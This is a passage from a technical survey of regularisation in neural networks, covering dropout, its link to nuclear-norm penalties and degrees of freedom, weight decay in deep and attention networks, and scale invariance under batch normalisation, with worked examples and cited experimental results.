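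Adapting the dropout rates also removes the guarantee that holds for a fixed rate in linear regression. Kaufman and Rosset give an example in which a stronger lasso penalty raises the degrees of freedom, and this example also applies to the averaged solution of a dropout rule equivalent to the lasso.

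## Dropout on the hidden units of a network

Dropout in a hidden layer removes units whose weights are still changing during training, whereas dropout in regression removes fixed features. The network can therefore adapt to the noise by spreading a function over more units, so the effect on complexity depends on the width of the layer as well as on the dropout rate.

### Thinned networks and co-adaptation

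Hinton's 2012 paper gave two explanations of why dropout helps. The first concerns co-adaptation, in which a unit is useful only alongside several specific units. Such combinations can fit chance patterns in the training set. When dropout removes each of a unit's partners half the time, the unit has to be useful in many different combinations. Srivastava and colleagues compare this to conspiracies, where ten plots of five people each are more likely to cause havoc than one plot that needs fifty people to play their parts.

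The second explanation is that the full network approximates the average prediction of the thinned networks that share its weights. With one hidden layer and a softmax output, which turns scores into probabilities, the full network's prediction is exactly the geometric mean of the thinned networks' probabilities, rescaled to add up to 1. This is because each score is a weighted sum of the hidden units, so the full network's score equals the average over all masks, and averaging scores is equivalent to taking the rescaled geometric mean of the probabilities. In deeper networks this no longer holds exactly, but Srivastava and colleagues had to average about 50 randomly thinned networks to match the full network's accuracy on handwritten digits (MNIST).

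Averaging lowered the degrees of freedom of Elder's decision trees, but those trees were fitted separately. The thinned networks in dropout share all their weights, so dropout doesn't necessarily give the same reduction.

Hinton and colleagues reported that the best standard network misclassified 160 of the 10,000 MNIST test images. Dropping half the hidden units and capping the size of each unit's incoming weights reduced this to about 130 errors, and also dropping 20% of the pixels reduced it to about 110. Part of the improvement came from the cap. Srivastava and colleagues later found that adding such a cap to a network with dropout lowered its error rate from 1.25% to 1.06%.

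### Tests of the dropout rate

In one of two tests of the dropout rate δ on MNIST, Srivastava and colleagues kept three hidden layers of 2,048 units and changed only δ. The test error was roughly flat for δ between 0.2 and 0.6 and rose on either side. At δ = 0.9 the test error was 2.7% and the training error was also high, so the network was underfitting.

In the other test they widened the layers as they raised δ, to keep an average of 256 units active in each of the first two layers and 512 in the third. At δ = 0.9, this required layers of 2,560, 2,560 and 5,120 units, and the test error was now only 1.7%. The best rate was about 0.4, and the usual 0.5 was close to optimal.

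Part of the harm at high dropout rates therefore came from the network's limited width. A rate of 0.9 leaves only about 205 of a layer's 2,048 units active. Analysis of a linear network suggests another reason why the wider layers did better.

### The penalty in a two-layer linear network

Take a network with m hidden units and no non-linearity. Unit j has incoming weights vⱼ and outgoing weights uⱼ, so the output is

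f(x) = Σⱼ uⱼ(vⱼ·x)

As in linear regression, dropout with the usual rescaling adds the variance of the output to the squared error. The masks are independent, so the variances of the units' contributions add up:

average loss = ‖y − f(x)‖² + γ Σⱼ ‖uⱼ‖²(vⱼ·x)², where γ = δ/(1 − δ)

This is exact at any dropout rate. If the inputs are uncorrelated and each has a mean square of 1, averaging over them turns the penalty into

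γ Σⱼ ‖uⱼ‖²‖vⱼ‖²

*On the Implicit Bias of Dropout* (Mianjy, Arora and Vidal, 2018) starts from this formula. Doubling vⱼ and halving uⱼ does not change the dropout penalty, though it would change an L2 penalty. The dropout penalty does depend on how the network divides its function among the hidden units.

Suppose a network with two inputs, two outputs and two hidden units multiplies the first input by 3 and leaves the second unchanged. If each hidden unit handles one input, the products ‖uⱼ‖‖vⱼ‖ are 3 and 1, and the penalty is γ(9 + 1) = 10γ. The network can also compute the same function with u₁ = v₁ = (√3, 1)/√2 and u₂ = v₂ = (√3, −1)/√2. Both products are then 2, and the penalty falls to γ(4 + 4) = 8γ.

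No arrangement can do better. For a fixed sum, the sum of squares is smallest when all the terms are equal, so the penalty is at least γ/m times the square of Σⱼ‖uⱼ‖‖vⱼ‖. That sum is never less than the nuclear norm of the matrix W that the network computes. Mianjy and colleagues proved that a network can always reach both limits at once. After training has found the best arrangement, the penalty on W is therefore

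(γ/m)‖W‖²∗

where ‖W‖∗ is the nuclear norm. In the example the singular values are 3 and 1, which gives γ × 4²/2 = 8γ.

### Lower rank, but less so in wide layers

Let M be the matrix that maps inputs to targets. With unlimited data, training minimises the squared distance between M and W plus this penalty. Setting the derivative with respect to each singular value of W to zero shows that dropout subtracts the same amount t from every singular value of M, and sets to zero those that are smaller than t:

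t = γS/(m + γk)

Here k is the number of singular values that survive and S is the sum of their original sizes. For a matrix with singular values 4, 2 and 1, the trained network has these:

| Dropout rate δ | 4 hidden units | 40 hidden units |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3.82, 1.82, 0.82 | 3.98, 1.98, 0.98 |
| 0.5 | 3, 1, 0 | 3.84, 1.84, 0.84 |
| 0.9 | 1.23, 0, 0 | 3.06, 1.06, 0.06 |

In the narrow network, dropout reduces the rank from 3 to 2 at δ = 0.5 and to 1 at δ = 0.9. In the wide network, the rank stays at 3 because the function is spread over more units, so dropping any one unit does less harm.

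The width also affects the degrees of freedom. With a single output, the best arrangement gives every hidden unit an equal share of the coefficients, and the penalty becomes γ/m times the sum of the squared fitted values. This holds whatever the correlations between the inputs. Training then multiplies the least-squares fit by 1/(1 + γ/m), so a network with p independent inputs has

df = p/(1 + γ/m)

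At δ = 0.5, the effective complexity is p/2 with one hidden unit, 0.91p with ten and 0.99p with a hundred. The widest network has almost the same effective complexity as it would without dropout, even though half its units are missing at every step. Srivastava and colleagues' rule that a layer of n units has a capacity of (1 − δ)n does not hold here.

The same formula is relevant to their tests of the dropout rate. If the width is fixed, γ/m grows without limit as δ approaches 1. If the average number of active units is fixed at c, γ/m equals δ/c and cannot exceed 1/c. A linear formula is only a rough guide to their ReLU networks, but it is consistent with the milder effect of high rates in the second test.

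Cavazza and colleagues (2018), in *Dropout as a Low-Rank Regularizer for Matrix Factorization*, had already linked dropout to the nuclear norm. According to Mianjy and colleagues, the earlier analysis needed a variable width and a dropout rate δ that adapts to it. For example, if the width grows from 10 to 100, δ has to rise from 0.5 to about 0.91 to keep γ/m constant. Mianjy and colleagues allowed any fixed rate and width in their own analysis. They also trained networks with 80 inputs, 120 outputs and 20 or 80 hidden units. The loss converged to the predicted minimum, and the products ‖uⱼ‖‖vⱼ‖ became equal, faster at higher dropout rates.

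*On Dropout and Nuclear Norm Regularization* (Mianjy and Arora, 2019) extended the link between dropout and the nuclear norm to deeper linear networks and to correlated inputs. When inputs are correlated, the nuclear norm applies to W multiplied by a matrix that depends on their correlations. Weight decay on both layers also leads to a nuclear norm penalty, though not a squared one.

### Film ratings

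Arora, Bartlett and colleagues (2020), in *Dropout: Explicit Forms and Capacity Control*, tested dropout on MovieLens, a set of 10 million ratings of 11,000 films by 72,000 users. The model gives each user and each film a list of m numbers, called factors, and predicts a rating from the sum of their products. Dropout removes a factor from both lists at once, as if it were a hidden unit. The penalty is again a squared nuclear norm divided by m, except that users and films with more ratings carry more weight. These are the test errors (root mean square) for three of the five sizes they tried:

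| Factors | No dropout, end of training | No dropout, best point | δ = 0.1 | δ = 0.2 | δ = 0.3 | δ = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.804 | 0.794 | 0.781 | 0.785 | 0.799 | 0.819 |
| 70 | 0.832 | 0.790 | 0.790 | 0.777 | 0.776 | 0.783 |
| 190 | 0.847 | 0.784 | 0.807 | 0.788 | 0.777 | 0.772 |

The best dropout rate rose from 0.1 with 30 factors to 0.4 with 190, as expected if width weakens the penalty. Higher rates raised the training error and narrowed the gap between training and test error. At its best rate, dropout also gave a lower test error than early stopping without dropout, even though Arora and colleagues used the test set to choose the stopping point.

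### A capacity bound for one hidden layer

The derivation of the penalty carries over to a network with one hidden layer of ReLUs, because the noise enters after the non-linearity. With a single output, the penalty is γQ, where

Q = Σⱼ uⱼ²aⱼ²

and aⱼ is the root-mean-square output of hidden unit j. Since dropout leaves the capacity of the whole network unchanged, Arora and colleagues bounded the capacity of a smaller set, which contains only the networks with Σⱼ|uⱼ|aⱼ ≤ α. Its Rademacher complexity is at most

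2α√(k/(βn))

where n is the number of examples, k is the number of independent directions in the inputs, and β comes from an assumption about the data. Since Σⱼ|uⱼ|aⱼ is at most √(mQ), a small dropout penalty puts a network in a set with small α. For a given Q, however, the bound grows with the square root of the width. Arora and colleagues proved a lower bound that grows at the same rate, so better proofs cannot remove this dependence.

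The assumption is that the inputs are "β-retentive", meaning that for every direction v, the mean square of max(0, v·x) is at least β times the mean square of v·x. A ReLU then can't remove nearly all of the signal, whatever its weights. Inputs that are symmetric around zero have β = ½. Images don't meet this condition, because pixel values are never negative and a unit with only negative weights therefore always outputs zero. Arora and colleagues therefore multiplied each training image by 1 or −1 at random, which yields a bound without β.

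They then trained networks to tell 4s from 7s in MNIST, with targets of 1 and −1. The gap between training and test error fell as the dropout rate rose from 0 to 0.75, and it grew with network width. Networks with a smaller α/√n had a smaller gap, so the bound ranks them correctly.

The bound is too loose to guarantee anything here. A network whose outputs are near 1 and −1 needs an α of at least about 1. For the sign-flipped data, the bound adds roughly 46α√(k/n) to twice the training error. With about 12,000 images and α = 1, the added term exceeds 4, the largest possible squared error, once k passes about 90, and MNIST images vary in several hundred directions. The theory also doesn't prove that training with dropout will reach a small α.

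### Does dropout prevent co-adaptation?

Arora and colleagues measured co-adaptation by how unevenly the hidden units contribute to the output, using |uⱼ|aⱼ as unit j's contribution. Higher dropout rates reduced co-adaptation on this measure by making the contributions more equal, which agrees with the linear theory.

Helmbold and Long (2017) studied dropout on the inputs and hidden units together in *Surprising properties of dropout in deep networks* and reached a different conclusion. Suppose a network has to output 1 when all its inputs are 1, and 0 when they are all 0. Positive weights are enough for this, but they proved that with more than 18 inputs and wide enough layers, the minimum of the averaged dropout loss always involves negative weights.

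An example with two inputs shows how negative weights help. At δ = 0.5, each surviving input becomes 2, so a unit that adds them gives 2 if one survives and 4 if both do. If one hidden unit instead computes max(0, x₁) and another computes max(0, x₂ − x₁), their sum is 2 whenever at least one input survives. The second unit contributes only when the first input is missing, which is arguably co-adaptation.

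In 1,000 pairs of training runs, with both networks in a pair starting from the same weights, the network with dropout ended up with more negative weights than the one without 584 times and fewer 338 times. Dropout therefore tends to increase the number of negative weights but does not always do so, and the random initial weights also affect the count.

I think both findings can be true, because dropping hidden units favours equal contributions from those units, while dropping inputs favours hidden units that compensate for one another's missing inputs.

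In *Analytic Theory of Dropout Regularization*, Mori and Mignacco (2025) derived equations for the whole course of training in a two-layer network that uses each example only once. They found that dropout reduces harmful correlations between hidden units and the impact of noisy labels, and that the best dropout rate rises with the noise. Because no example is reused, dropout helps here without narrowing a gap between training and test error.

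### Where deep networks differ from weight decay

Helmbold and Long also proved that, as in linear regression, rescaling the inputs does not change which functions dropout favours, because the first layer's weights can adjust to compensate. Dropout's penalty also stays the same when one layer's weights are multiplied by a positive constant and another's are divided by it, provided the offsets change to match. An L2 penalty depends on both the scale of the inputs and the relative scale of the layers' weights. In an experiment with ten training examples and input scales from 0.5 to 1.5, the training error was insensitive to the input scale under dropout, but not under weight decay.

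The dropout penalty can grow exponentially with depth, but only if the output does too. In a network with 10 inputs, 10 units in every hidden layer, and all weights and inputs equal to 1, each extra layer multiplies the output by 10 and the penalty at δ = 0.5 by a little over 100, but adds only 100 to the sum of squared weights. If the weights shrink so that the output stays at 1, the penalty grows much more slowly. With 10 inputs and 100 units in each hidden layer, for example, it rises from 0.11 for two layers of weights to 0.20 for ten.

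Another difference is that the penalty can be negative and can depend on the labels. Helmbold and Long's example is a network with two inputs, two hidden ReLUs, and all weights equal to 1. For the input (1, −1), both hidden units and the network output zero. If the target is 8, the squared error is 64. With δ = 0.5, dropout sometimes removes only the negative input, which can make the output positive. The average error falls to 54, so the penalty is −10. If the target is 0, the same weights have a penalty of +6.

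Raising the dropout rate doesn't always raise the penalty either. With a target of 8, the penalty in this example is −2.7 at δ = 0.1, −10 at δ = 0.5 and +22 at δ = 0.8. These complications arise because dropout changes the average input to a later ReLU and therefore the ReLU's average output, much as Gaussian noise does when it carries an input across a kink. When dropout acts only on the last hidden layer and the loss is squared error, the penalty is never negative, does not depend on the labels and rises with δ for fixed weights.

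### The averaged penalty and the gradient noise

The random masks also add noise to the gradient at each training step. In *The Implicit and Explicit Regularization Effects of Dropout*, Wei, Kakade and Ma (2020) separated what they call the explicit effect of the averaged penalty from the implicit effect of the noise.

They drew k masks for each example and averaged the loss over them before each step. This leaves the expected loss unchanged but divides the variance of the mask noise by k, so k would make little difference if only the penalty mattered. They trained LSTMs, an older type of language model, on two small collections of text. As k increased, predictions on validation text became clearly worse, though even with 32 masks they were better than without dropout.

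Wei and colleagues tested whether the missing noise was responsible by putting it back. They computed the gradient for each of two more masks, scaled the difference between the two gradients to restore the original variance, and added the result to the update. With four masks and this added noise, the models performed as well as with ordinary dropout.

They also derived a formula for the explicit penalty in deep networks by taking a Taylor expansion and dropping the term with the network's second derivatives, as Bishop did for input noise. For each hidden unit, the penalty multiplies the squared activation by a measure of how strongly that unit affects the predictions. The measure gives most weight to words that the model considers plausible but not certain. These are the results on Penn Treebank, a collection of about 900,000 words and symbols. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts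 text, so lower is better.

| Training | Best validation perplexity |
|---|---|
| L2 penalty, tuned | 112.0 |
| Explicit dropout penalty | 84.5 |
| Explicit dropout penalty and noise | 73.0 |
| Ordinary dropout | 73.8 |

The best perplexity without dropout was around 120, so the explicit penalty accounts for most of the improvement. Weighting words by their plausibility is essential to the penalty. When Wei and colleagues weighted all words equally, the perplexity was 108.8 even after tuning, hardly better than with an L2 penalty.

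The benefit of the noise from using fewer masks disappeared with more data. On a fifth of WikiText-103, a Transformer reached a perplexity of 46.1 with one or two masks per example and 47.4 with four. On the full data set, which has about 103 million tokens, it reached 23.4 with one mask and 23.1 with two or four, compared with 29.5 without regularisation. All of these data sets are much smaller than those used to train current language models.

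In linear regression, mask noise adds variance to the weights but leaves the degrees of freedom unchanged. The LSTM results show that noise can improve predictions in a deep network, presumably by leading training to a different solution. Wei and colleagues did not measure degrees of freedom, so it remains unclear how the noise changes effective complexity.

### Interactions between inputs

An interaction is an effect that depends on several variables jointly, such as a product x₁x₂ of two unrelated inputs with mean zero. Lengerich, Xing and Caruana (2021), in *Dropout as a Regularizer of Interaction Effects*, argue that dropout mainly suppresses interactions among many variables. If dropout removes each input independently with probability δ, it keeps all k inputs of a product with probability (1 − δ)ᵏ. At δ = 0.5, that is 50% for a single input, 25% for a pair and 6.25% for a group of four.

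Lengerich and colleagues did not rescale the surviving inputs. Rescaling keeps the average of a product of k inputs unchanged but divides its mean square by (1 − δ)ᵏ. If a linear regression uses such products as features, and the inputs are independent with mean zero, dropout with this rescaling therefore multiplies each coefficient by (1 − δ)ᵏ. Each product then contributes (1 − δ)ᵏ degrees of freedom instead of 1, which extends the earlier result for single features.

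The number of possible interactions among k inputs grows rapidly with k, and Lengerich and colleagues say that this growth and the shrinkage from dropout "effectively cancel". That is too strong for the dropout rates people normally use, which slow the growth without stopping it. With 25 inputs there are 300 possible pairs and 2,300 triples. At δ = 0.5 the pairs contribute 75 degrees of freedom and the triples about 288, and the total for each group size keeps rising until groups of eight.

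Lengerich and colleagues trained neural networks on 1,500 examples with 25 random inputs and targets that were pure noise, so everything the networks learned was overfitting. They approximated each trained network with decision trees, first allowing only effects of single inputs, then pairs, then triples, and recorded how much each stage added. Dropout on the inputs and dropout on the hidden units both reduced the total, and both shrank higher-order interactions the most. Input dropout had just as strong an effect when the hidden layers grew from 32 to 128 units.

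For dropout on hidden units, k is the number of interacting hidden units rather than inputs. A single hidden unit can already combine many inputs, so this form of dropout does not directly limit how many inputs interact.

On the same noise data, weight decay reduced interactions only modestly at strengths that allowed stable training. At strengths above 0.2, the networks learned constant functions, which have no interactions or other effects. Helmbold and Long had proved that this can happen in a simple two-layer network, where the best solution sets all the weights to zero once the strength passes a finite threshold. In ridge regression, the weights all reach zero only as the strength goes to infinity.

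If dropout suppresses interactions, the best dropout rate should be lower when the true function contains them. Lengerich and colleagues tested this by adding k random features and an extra class to a set of newsgroup posts. A post belonged to the extra class if all k features exceeded 0.5. The best rate fell from 0.375 for k = 1 to 0.25 for k = 2 and 0.125 for k = 3. However, the extra class also shrank from half of the posts to an eighth, so the number of interacting features was not the only thing that changed. On New York bicycle-hire data, where demand depends on combinations of hour, day and week, the best rate was zero.

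## Weight decay in networks with several layers

In ridge regression, an L2 penalty shrinks every coefficient without setting any to zero, but in a network with two or more layers, the same penalty can set part of the function to exactly zero. This difference arises because the signal is multiplied by a weight in each successive layer.

### A product of weights

Take a network with one input, no non-linearity and L weights in a row. It multiplies its input by c = w₁w₂⋯w_L. Many sets of weights give the same c, but their penalties differ. For c = 4, the weights 4 and 1 have a sum of squares of 17, while 2 and 2 have a sum of only 8. The arithmetic mean of the squared weights can't be smaller than their geometric mean, which is |c|^(2/L), so

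(λ/2) Σ wᵢ² ≥ (λL/2)|c|^(2/L)

The two sides are equal when all the weights have the same size. Minimising the penalised loss therefore makes the weights equal in size, and the right-hand side becomes the penalty on c. This penalty is (λ/2)c² for one weight, λ|c| for two and (3λ/2)|c|^(2/3) for three.

The penalty pulls c towards zero with a force of λ|c|^(2/L − 1). With one weight (L = 1), the force shrinks as c approaches zero. With two, it is λ whatever the size of c, and with three or more it grows without limit as c approaches zero.

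Suppose c has to match a target y, with loss ½(c − y)² and λ = 0.5. These are the best values of c:

| Target | 1 weight (ridge) | 2 weights | 3 weights | 4 weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.27 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.33 | 1.50 | 1.57 | 1.61 |

Ridge regression shrinks every target to two thirds of its value. With weight decay, a product of two weights gives the target minus 0.5, or zero if the target is smaller than 0.5. Products of more weights give zero up to a higher threshold, but shrink the targets above it less.

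Shrinking a fit doesn't always lower its degrees of freedom. With two weights, raising the target from 1 to 1.1 raises the fit from 0.5 to 0.6, so the fit is as sensitive to the target as it would be without weight decay. With three weights, the best c jumps from 0 to about 0.59 when the target passes 1.19. If the target has a mean of 1.19 and normal noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, this product has about 3 degrees of freedom, compared with 1 without decay. With the same noise, it has almost none when the mean is well below 1.19 and slightly more than 1 when the mean is well above it. This calculation assumes that training always finds the best c, but it may not, because with three or more weights c = 0 is a local minimum for any target.

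Kolb, Weber and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Weight Factorization*, use the effect on purpose. They replace every weight in a network with a product of D factors and apply an ordinary L2 penalty to the factors. They prove that the factorised problem has the same local and global minima as penalising |w|^(2/D) in the original network. Using more than two factors usually gave a better trade-off between sparsity and accuracy than using two, but made the networks harder to train. Standard starting values made the products nearly zero, and sparsity appeared only when the learning rate was large enough. In one test with four factors, a network trained at a low learning rate wasn't sparse but generalised as well as one that was 99.4% sparse.

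### Products of matrices

In a network with two linear layers, the product of the weight matrices is W = ABᵀ. The argument for a product of two weights applies to each singular value of W. For a given W, the smallest possible value of (λ/2)(‖A‖² + ‖B‖²) is λ‖W‖∗, where ‖W‖∗ is the nuclear norm.

This minimum was already well known. *Weight decay induces low-rank attention layers* (Kobayashi, Akram and von Oswald, 2024) proves that the local minima also match, for any differentiable loss, if both problems have the same limit on the rank of W. It also shows that the two penalties become nearly equal long before training converges. The loss changes AᵀA and BᵀB by equal amounts, so only the decay affects the difference between them. With very small gradient steps, that difference shrinks in proportion to e^(−2λt), where t is training time.

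Suppose the inputs are uncorrelated with equal variance, and the best unpenalised matrix has singular values 4, 2 and 1. With λ = 1.5, the two-layer network learns a matrix with singular values 2.5, 0.5 and 0. A single matrix trained with the same penalty has singular values 1.6, 0.8 and 0.4, so its rank stays at 3. The nuclear-norm penalty from weight decay in the two-layer network doesn't weaken as the hidden layer gets wider, unlike the one from dropout.

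The rank doesn't determine the degrees of freedom, because the targets also influence which directions survive.

### ReLU units and changes of slope

Much of this carries over to networks with one hidden layer of ReLUs. Multiplying a unit's incoming weights v and its offset by a positive constant, and dividing its outgoing weight u by the same constant, leaves the output unchanged. When the constant is chosen to minimize the penalty, the penalty on the unit is λ|u|‖v‖. Weight decay therefore acts like a lasso on whole units and can remove some of them. Neyshabur, Tomioka and Srebro (2014), in *In Search of the Real Inductive Bias*, pointed out that weight decay on an infinitely wide network of this kind amounts to an absolute-value penalty on the top layer.

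Savarese, Evron and colleagues (2019), in *How do infinite width bounded norm networks look in function space?*, worked out what this means for the fitted function f when there is a single input. If the penalty doesn't apply to the offsets, the smallest penalty with which a wide enough network can represent f is

λ max(∫|f″(x)| dx, |f′(−∞) + f′(+∞)|)

The integral is the total change in slope. Each ReLU adds a kink, which increases the penalty by the size of the change in slope there. For example, a function that rises with slope 1 and then falls with slope −1 has a total change of 2, whether it turns sharply or gradually. A zigzag with ten such turns has a total of 20. This penalty applies along the whole line, whereas the gradient penalty from input noise applies only at the training inputs.

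For N data points, one of the best fits always consists of at most N + 1 straight pieces with kinks at the data, however many hidden units there are. Other fits can be equally good. Savarese and colleagues trained networks with 20 and 100 hidden units to fit ten points exactly, using λ = 0.00001. Both reached the lowest possible cost but learned different functions between the points.

Since both networks fit all ten targets, each has ten degrees of freedom. Very weak decay can therefore select a smoother function without reducing the degrees of freedom, much as it selects the shortest weight vector in Krogh and Hertz's linear network. Stronger decay removes kinks, and the network no longer fits the targets exactly.

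*A Function Space View of Bounded Norm Infinite Width ReLU Nets* (Ongie and Soudry, 2019) extended the formula to several inputs. With several inputs, the total change in slope becomes a more complicated measure based on the Radon transform, which integrates a function over every hyperplane. *Banach Space Representer Theorems for Neural Networks and Ridge Splines* (Parhi and Nowak, 2020) showed that networks of finite width solve a family of such smoothing problems, with penalties related to weight decay.

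The link to splines also holds in practice. Zhang and Wang (2022), in *Deep Learning meets Nonparametric Regression*, compared ReLU networks with one hidden layer to trend filtering, a spline method that penalises changes in slope. As the penalty increased, both methods produced fits with fewer kinks, and these fits matched almost perfectly.

### Deep subnetworks in parallel

Zhang and Wang mainly studied a deeper architecture, in which many separate ReLU subnetworks receive the same input and the network adds up their outputs. If each subnetwork has L layers, one can again move scale between layers without changing the output. For a given data set, weight decay then amounts to a cap on Σⱼ|aⱼ|^(2/L), where aⱼ is the overall scale of subnetwork j. With ten or more layers, the exponent is at most 0.2, which strongly favours using a few subnetworks and switching off the rest.

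They used this to bound the error of the best-fitting network. Once there are enough subnetworks, adding more doesn't worsen the bound, so only λ needs tuning. As depth increases, the rate at which the error falls with sample size approaches the best rate any method can achieve, including for functions that are smooth in some places and rough in others. Methods with a fixed hat matrix, such as smoothing splines, cannot reach that rate.

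However, the guarantee requires many layers. For functions of one input whose second derivative has bounded total variation, the best possible error falls as n^(−0.86), and the best method with a fixed hat matrix achieves n^(−0.83). The bound for a parallel network falls only as n^(−0.73) with 12 layers, and it falls faster than the error of the best fixed method only beyond 62 layers. It also assumes that training finds the global minimum.

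In the experiments, networks with 10 or 12 layers did better than this bound suggests. They adapted to local changes in smoothness about as well as trend filtering, and reached a low error with far fewer degrees of freedom than smoothing splines needed. Most subnetworks ended up with constant outputs. An ordinary fully connected network with nearly as many parameters behaved more like a smoothing spline, so the benefit seems to depend on the parallel structure.

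Zhang and Wang estimated the degrees of freedom from Efron's identity. They generated the data themselves, so they could compare each fit with the true function as well as the noisy targets. They also added a correction that leaves the estimate's expected value unchanged but makes the estimate less noisy when there are few degrees of freedom.

The estimates generally rose as λ fell, but levelled off as λ approached zero:

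| Target function | Samples | Degrees of freedom with almost no decay |
|---|---|---|
| Piecewise cubic | 256 | about 30 |
| Doppler (waves of changing frequency) | 1,000 | about 80 |

The network for the Doppler function had 2,000 subnetworks and roughly 2.3 million parameters. In contrast, as its penalty approached zero, trend filtering fitted every noisy target exactly, so it had as many degrees of freedom as samples.

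Weight decay reduced effective complexity over much of the range, but it can't have caused most of the gap between 2.3 million and 80, since the gap was there with almost no decay. Zhang and Wang didn't know the cause, but suggested that the optimiser might settle in a local minimum that generalises better than the global one, or that the plateau might be related to double descent. Their training method may also matter, since they built the networks up layer by layer without decay and added decay only at the end.

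The raw estimates fell slightly when λ was very close to zero. Zhang and Wang smoothed the curve with a method that allows it to move in only one direction, so the smoothed curve can't show whether this reversal was real.

### Rank in trained networks

Galanti, Gupte and colleagues (2022), in *Characterizing the Implicit Bias of Regularized SGD in Rank Minimization*, found another way for weight decay to lower rank, which doesn't require training to minimise the penalised loss. In a fully connected layer, the gradient from one example is the product of a column and a row, so its rank is at most 1. A batch of B examples gives an update of rank at most B. Decay multiplies older updates by 1 − 2αλ at every step, where α is the learning rate, so the weights soon consist mostly of recent updates. To within a relative error ε, the rank is eventually at most

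B ln(2/ε)/(2αλ)

The bound doesn't depend on the data or the layer's width, but it is loose. With B = 6, α = 0.1, λ = 0.008 and ε = 0.3, the bound is about 7,100, so it restricts only very wide layers. With B = 128 and λ = 0.0005, it rises to about 2.4 million. The proof covers stochastic gradient descent but not Adam, whose rescaling can raise the rank of an update.

The direction of the effect was right, however. When Galanti and colleagues trained ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, on CIFAR-10, ranks fell with stronger decay, higher learning rates and smaller batches. Without weight decay, batch size hardly affected the rank. They saw similar patterns in other architectures, including networks with normalisation layers, where the size of the weights doesn't restrict the function in the usual way.

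Chen, Yi and Yang proved in *Towards Better Generalization* (2024) the stronger result that, in ReLU networks, sufficient training with stochastic gradient descent and weight decay makes a weight matrix approximately rank two. *Deep Neural Regression Collapse* (2026) again found that low-rank weights depended on the strength of the decay. On a regression data set, networks trained with λ = 0.001 developed low-rank weights aligned with their features, but networks trained with λ = 0.0001 or less did not develop that alignment.

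Attention layers, which let each token in a language model draw on other tokens, fit the theory of matrix products more closely because they use pairs of matrices with no non-linearity in between. The product of the query and key matrices determines how strongly two tokens interact, and the product of the value and projection matrices determines what information passes between them.

Kobayashi and colleagues trained language models with 125 million parameters using AdamW. They measured rank as the share of singular values needed to make up 95% of their sum. Stronger decay clearly lowered the rank of both products, and even the common setting of 0.1 had a noticeable effect. In the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, they found that the paired matrices were nearly balanced, as the theory predicts if weight decay has acted as a nuclear-norm penalty.

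Han and colleagues saw a weaker effect in larger and more recent models. In a model with about 1 billion parameters, a weight decay of 0.1 left the query-key and value-projection products close to full rank. A decay of 1.0 roughly halved the rank of the query-key product but barely changed that of the value-projection product.

### Where low rank helped and where it hurt

The evidence from image classifiers is mixed. Galanti and colleagues found that, among networks that fit the training set perfectly, those trained with smaller batches had lower ranks and higher test accuracy. But batch size affects more than rank, and they concluded that the low-rank bias made only a marginal difference and was probably not necessary for good generalisation.

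Kobayashi and colleagues varied the decay in the attention layers separately from the decay in the feed-forward layers, which process each token on its own. These are the test perplexities (lower is better):

| Feed-forward decay | Attention decay 0 | Attention decay 0.1 | Attention decay 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 11.92 | 12.02 |
| 0.1 | 11.72 | 11.67 | 11.70 |
| 0.25 | 11.63 | 11.52 | 11.58 |

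Moderately reducing the rank of the attention products seems to have helped a little, but reducing it further cancelled some or all of the gain. Decay in the feed-forward layers mattered more. The differences between the last two columns are small, with standard errors of up to 0.03.

In Han and colleagues' Llama-2 models, the rank of the value-projection product stayed stable up to a weight decay of 1.0. Above that, the rank collapsed and performance dropped significantly. A decay of 1.0 gave the best results after fine-tuning on reasoning tasks in all the models they trained on 20 tokens per parameter. They suggest that the lower query-key rank kept the models from fitting noise in the pre-training text, but they didn't test this separately from the other effects of weight decay.

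A more direct test is to use a penalty that targets rank. In *Spectral Weight Decay*, Andriianov, Veprikov and Beznosikov (2026) subtract a constant from each singular value of a weight matrix at every step, whereas ordinary decay multiplies them all by the same factor. In a language model with 257 million parameters, this cut the average effective rank by a factor of 2.17 and raised validation loss by 1.1%. The lower rank made the models easier to compress. If they allowed a 4% increase in loss, they could compress a 500-million-parameter model by a factor of 1.89, compared with 1.14 after ordinary weight decay.

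Low rank helped most when many labels were wrong. Andriianov and colleagues trained networks on 3,000 handwritten digits and replaced 60% of the labels at random. At the end of training, networks with the low-rank penalty were up to 17.8 percentage points more accurate on clean test images than those with ordinary decay, and had memorised fewer of the wrong labels. The researchers deliberately didn't stop training early, though doing so might have prevented some of the memorisation under either penalty. Substantially reducing rank raised validation loss much more steeply with Muon than with Adam.

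## Weight decay in image classifiers with normalisation layers

In the networks discussed so far, the size of the weights affects the output. Most modern image classifiers contain normalisation layers, which cancel the effect of the size of the weights that come before them. An L2 penalty on those weights therefore cannot simplify the function directly, but weight decay still improves these classifiers, sometimes by several percentage points.

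### Scale invariance

Batch normalisation, the best-known kind, acts on the input to each unit. Suppose a unit with weights w computes z = w·x for every example in a batch. Batch normalisation replaces z with

(z − m)/s

where m and s are the mean and standard deviation of z over the batch. It then multiplies the result by one learned number and adds another. Multiplying w by a positive constant c also multiplies z, m and s by c, so the output stays the same. The loss therefore satisfies L(cw) = L(w), a property called scale invariance.

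Halving the weights w of a layer followed by normalisation cuts their L2 penalty to a quarter without changing the function the network computes. The network can therefore compute the same function with an arbitrarily small penalty on these weights, so the penalty doesn't favour simpler functions. Van Laarhoven (2017) concluded from this in *L2 Regularization versus Batch and Weight Normalization* that an L2 penalty has no regularising effect when combined with normalisation. The argument doesn't cover the last layer, which usually has no normalisation after it.

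### The effective step size

The size of the weights still matters during training. Differentiating L(cw) = L(w) with respect to w gives

∇L(cw) = ∇L(w)/c

so weights half as long have gradients twice as large. Let r be the length of w and u = w/r its direction, which is all that affects the function. The gradient at w is ∇L(u)/r. A step with learning rate α therefore moves w by α‖∇L(u)‖/r, which is α‖∇L(u)‖/r² as a fraction of its length. The direction changes as if w had length 1 and the learning rate were

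α_eff = α/r²

Halving the weights quadruples this effective learning rate. Weight decay therefore makes the network change faster, the opposite of what one would expect from a regulariser.

Changing the length of w doesn't change the loss, so the gradient is always perpendicular to w. By Pythagoras' theorem, gradient steps can only lengthen w, while decay shortens it. If decay removes a fraction κ of w per step and G is the typical size of ∇L(u), then

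rₜ₊₁² = (1 − κ)²rₜ² + α²G²/rₜ²

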